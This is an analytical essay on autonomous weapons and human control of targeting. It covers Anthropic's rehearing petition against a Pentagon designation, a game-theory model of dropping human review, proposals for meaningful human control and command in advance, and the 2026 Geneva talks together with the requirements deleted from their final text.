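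On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing of its case over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a security risk (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). It argues that the judges turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that it had no chance to respond before the designation. On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

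The judges were deciding how far the Pentagon's power over its suppliers goes, and a final ruling wouldn't settle whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The government can reasonably argue that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, rather than a company with a contract. Anthropic can answer that nobody has to sell a product for every purpose, and that refusing to sell isn't sabotage.

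The contract clause would also have done little to limit the use of chatbots to help choose targets. The *Washington Post* reported, according to IANS, that one of the company's chatbots had helped American forces pick out almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If officers approved those targets, the weapons that struck them weren't fully autonomous, so this use wouldn't have violated the condition on weapons.

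### The argument from competition

Carns and the authors of the American doctrine rely on much the same reasoning:

1. An opponent will remove human review from its attacks.
2. The side that acts faster usually wins.
3. Human review makes a force slower.
4. A force that keeps human review therefore fights with a handicap, and must be ready to give it up.

The prediction that opponents will drop human review is plausible for at least some weapons. Russia has apparently sent a drone to Zaporizhzhia without a radio link, and Ukraine is testing software that selects targets. But the prediction can help to make itself true if each side drops review because it expects the other to.

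In a simple model, two equal armies each decide whether to keep human review. If only one drops it, that army gains 3 points from its advantage and the other loses 3. An army that drops review also loses 1 point through mistakes, such as wasted missiles and friendly aircraft shot down. So an army that drops review alone scores 2 and its opponent scores −3. If both drop it, each scores −1, and if both keep it, each scores 0. Each army does better by dropping review whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both drop it than if they both keep it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is an agreement that both sides can check.

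If mistakes lose an army 4 points instead of 1, an army that drops review alone gets −1, instead of the 0 it would get by keeping review. If its opponent has already dropped review, it gets −4 by doing the same and −3 by keeping it. Keeping review is therefore the better choice whatever its opponent does, even without a treaty. So the argument depends on whether the benefit of the lead outweighs the harm from the mistakes, and that varies a great deal between kinds of combat.

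Speed matters most against incoming missiles. The Patriot crews in 2003 could lose their only chance to hit a missile while asking for permission, and in such a case a requirement to approve every shot is a handicap. Mistakes also do serious harm, but some of the fixes that would have helped those crews would have added no delay.

Review usually delays a planned attack much less than it seems to. Suppose 20 officers each spend ten minutes on a target. Together they review 120 targets an hour and finish a list of 1,000 in eight hours and twenty minutes. A force that launches at the same rate without any review would start and finish ten minutes earlier, so review gives the enemy ten extra minutes in total, not ten for each target. If the targets are buildings, the officers can review them all before the war starts, which eliminates the delay.

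In the hard case between these, a crew fires a rocket from a truck and drives off after fifteen minutes. If the nearest missile needs eight minutes to arrive, the army has seven minutes to find the truck, check it and approve the attack. A ten-minute review would let the truck escape, and it may fire again the next day. The competitive argument is strong here. But a rocket launcher is one of the easier things to identify, so a trained officer with a clear picture may need only a minute or two. An army can also keep an armed drone overhead, which cuts the flight time and leaves more time for the decision.

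### Review as an advantage

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, expects AI to determine targets one day. He also told a conference in 2026 that people must have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Commanders have selfish reasons to want accurate targeting, since it wastes fewer missiles. Suppose an army has 100 missiles and a long target list on which one entry in five is a decoy or an abandoned building. If it works down the list unchecked, about 80 missiles hit something useful. If a review removes half the bad entries, 80 of every 90 remaining entries are good, and about 89 missiles hit something useful. Those nine extra hits matter a lot when missiles take months to replace.

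Review also helps against an enemy who studies the software, because an army that knows which shapes or signals a program reacts to can produce fakes in large numbers. A weapon that makes alarming mistakes may also become unavailable, as happened when the Air Force took over the Patriots' decision to fire.

This is a good reply to the claim that review is only a handicap, but an army's self-interest in checking targets protects civilians unevenly. That interest is strongest when a mistake wastes something scarce or kills the army's own people. The bombs dropped on junior targets in Gaza were cheap, unguided and plentiful, and misidentifying a target did the army very little harm. An army with plenty of bombs and little concern for the people under them could correctly conclude that more checking wouldn't help it win. The case for checking then has to rest on the law and on the value of those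 people's lives.

### The parts of meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* spread from campaigners to diplomats after 2013. People who use it disagree about the details, but most definitions require information, time, the power to intervene, and limits on where and for how long a weapon can attack.

Devitt has proposed *meaningful human command* for combat that is too fast for people to deliberate during the fighting. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive telling doctors what they may do if the patient later cannot speak. Similarly, a commander would deliberate beforehand, write down what the weapon may attack and under which conditions, and sign the document.

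| Part | Control during an attack | Command in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An officer sees current evidence about this particular target | The commander studies the test results, the area and who lives there |
| Time | The officer has long enough to read the evidence and doubt it | The commander takes the time before launch |
| Power to intervene | The officer can refuse or stop the attack | The weapon stops or returns when it reaches a limit |
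| Area and duration | Limits keep the number of targets manageable | Limits do most of the work |

Limits on area and duration hold up best in fast combat because they work even if nobody is watching. A weapon that may search 4 square kilometres for half an hour covers 2 square-kilometre-hours, while one that may search 100 square kilometres for six hours covers 600. If a farm vehicle that the software would mistake for a tank turns up once in every 50 square-kilometre-hours, the small mission meets 0.04 of them on average and the large one meets 12, so a commander who approves the large mission should expect it to kill farmers.

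As combat speeds up, human supervisors first lose the power to stop a particular attack, because a veto takes time. They may still be able to stop the next attack, which matters when a machine keeps repeating the same mistake.

A commander who signs a weapon's limits in advance can know its error rate and the layout of a village, but not that a wedding party will arrive at noon. The longer the gap between signature and attack, the less meaningful the approval, so a sensible directive would expire after hours rather than weeks. Signing in advance also gives the commander time to deliberate, but a general under pressure for more missions can still sign a page of limits in twenty seconds.

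Command in advance assigns responsibility better than Champagne and Tonkens's blank check does, because the commander has made a real decision about the limits and can be blamed if they were reckless. The comparison with medicine is weaker, because a patient consents to what happens to her own body, while a commander makes the decision for people who never agreed to it. Command in advance therefore seems an acceptable substitute for approval at the time when the threat leaves no time and few civilians are near. An order given the day before is a poor reason not to check the target when an officer could have done so.

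### What the experts in Geneva agreed

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's members accepted the principle that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but, like Arkin, they didn't specify which human should be responsible.

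In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts three years to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair kept a draft that the group revised at each session. At the September 2025 session, states were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At the same session, 42 states declared they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft.

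The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the final text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, and that it restricts systems that can't operate within the laws of war.

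American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, behind closed doors. IANS lists what disappeared, drawing on the *Post* and on Human Rights Watch:

- A requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.
- A requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.
- References to explainability and traceability, meaning that people can later find out how a system reached its result.
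- References to the design and development of weapons.
- A provision on ethical considerations, and the reference to international law as a whole. The text now mentions only the law of armed conflict.

Several of these matter directly for responsibility. Without traceability, an investigator may know that a weapon chose the wrong target but not whether the developer, the planner or the commander caused the error. The references to design covered the stage at which people decide what a weapon can recognise and whether anyone can call it back. The builders of the Zaporizhzhia drone decided at that stage to leave out its antenna.

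The objecting states could say that existing duties already cover much of this requirement, since an army that can't predict what its weapon will do can hardly direct it at lawful targets. But if they already met the requirement, keeping it would have required little change from them, so it is odd that they spent their last day removing the words.

### 163 states and the consensus rule

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state could block the call, but its resolutions aren't binding.

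The review conference of the weapons convention followed from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Under the convention's consensus rule, however, one objection is enough to stop a proposal. The positions were roughly these:

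- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press puts the number of states that wanted binding rules fairly soon at around 100.
- The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. *The Guardian* singled out Russia for dragging out the talks, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.
- Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one, although it is developing such weapons itself.
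- Britain joined the final consensus. It had previously considered existing law sufficient.

The compromise gives the experts another two years to work on an instrument about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity.

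Nakamitsu's description is partly fair, since states that had only discussed elements of an instrument will now develop one. But in 2028 the same states will decide under the same consensus rule, and the United States and Russia have given no sign that they want to be bound. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 by negotiating outside this convention and its consensus rule. Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, began to withdraw from it. A treaty without the major military powers can influence what many armies buy, but it does little to reassure a country that fears one of those powers.

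Checking compliance would be difficult even if everyone joined. Inspectors can count missiles, but to tell whether a drone waits for approval they would probably have to look at records of past attacks, because the answer may depend on a line of code that a soldier can change in a minute. The references to traceability would have helped with this.

### Whether the rules would cover target lists

The draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A system has to do all three to fit this description. Lavender marked people but didn't attack them, and Maven proposed a building as a target, which people then approved. If the final instrument keeps this description, it won't cover software that produces target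 lists.

The deleted requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI came closest to addressing the problem. Because the talks were about autonomous weapons, it might have covered only targets found by such a weapon itself. But it would have put into an international text the idea that someone must check what a machine proposes, and states could later have extended it to target lists.

The description would also make the rules easy for armies to avoid. If any human intervention takes a weapon outside the rules, a manufacturer can add a button, and the weapon will no longer count as autonomous if a soldier presses it every few seconds. States could prevent this by specifying what the person must know and how much time they must have for the approval to count. That would require them to define meaningful human control, and they have failed to agree on a definition for more than a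 decade.

In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) instead recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to *military objectives by nature*, meaning objects that are military however they are used, such as tanks and rocket launchers. These limits would be much easier to apply because they concern what a weapon may attack rather than what an officer was thinking. They would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, but they would still not cover target lists approved by humans.

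### The Hornet and the Gaza lists under these rules

If the present American directive had applied to the Patriot battery that shot down Nathan White's Hornet in 2003, the battery would probably have been exempt from the senior review because it was a supervised defence against missiles. The directive's general standards on testing and clear controls would still have applied, and they address what went wrong fairly well. A console that plainly showed the battery was in automatic mode might have stopped the tactical director from ordering the launchers to ready. Realistic tests with crowded airspace should have produced some of the false tracks before the war. But the Army had already failed to act on early signs of this trouble, so a duty to test would have helped only if somebody also had a duty to act on the results.

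A rule that a human must approve every shot might have saved White too, although the crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire and was wrong. The useful parts of the Geneva text would have been the deleted reliability requirement and the references to traceability. The traceability references would have made it harder to send a battalion to war without a working data recorder.

The target lists in Gaza are a harder test of these rules. Israel isn't bound by the American directive, and even if it had adopted the same text, the senior review wouldn't have applied, because officers selected the targets and Lavender wasn't a weapon. The reported twenty-second check would also have met a rule that required only human review. A requirement of meaningful human control would have changed more, because officers would have had to see the evidence against a man and have time to read it, so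 they couldn't have approved him as a target on the sound of his voice.

Meaningful human command would have required a named general to sign off on the score at which a man became a target and on the number of civilian deaths officers could accept in killing him. Investigators would then have known whom to question. But a general willing to allow fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for a junior militant might have signed anyway, and the officers below could have cited the signature to defend their own decisions.
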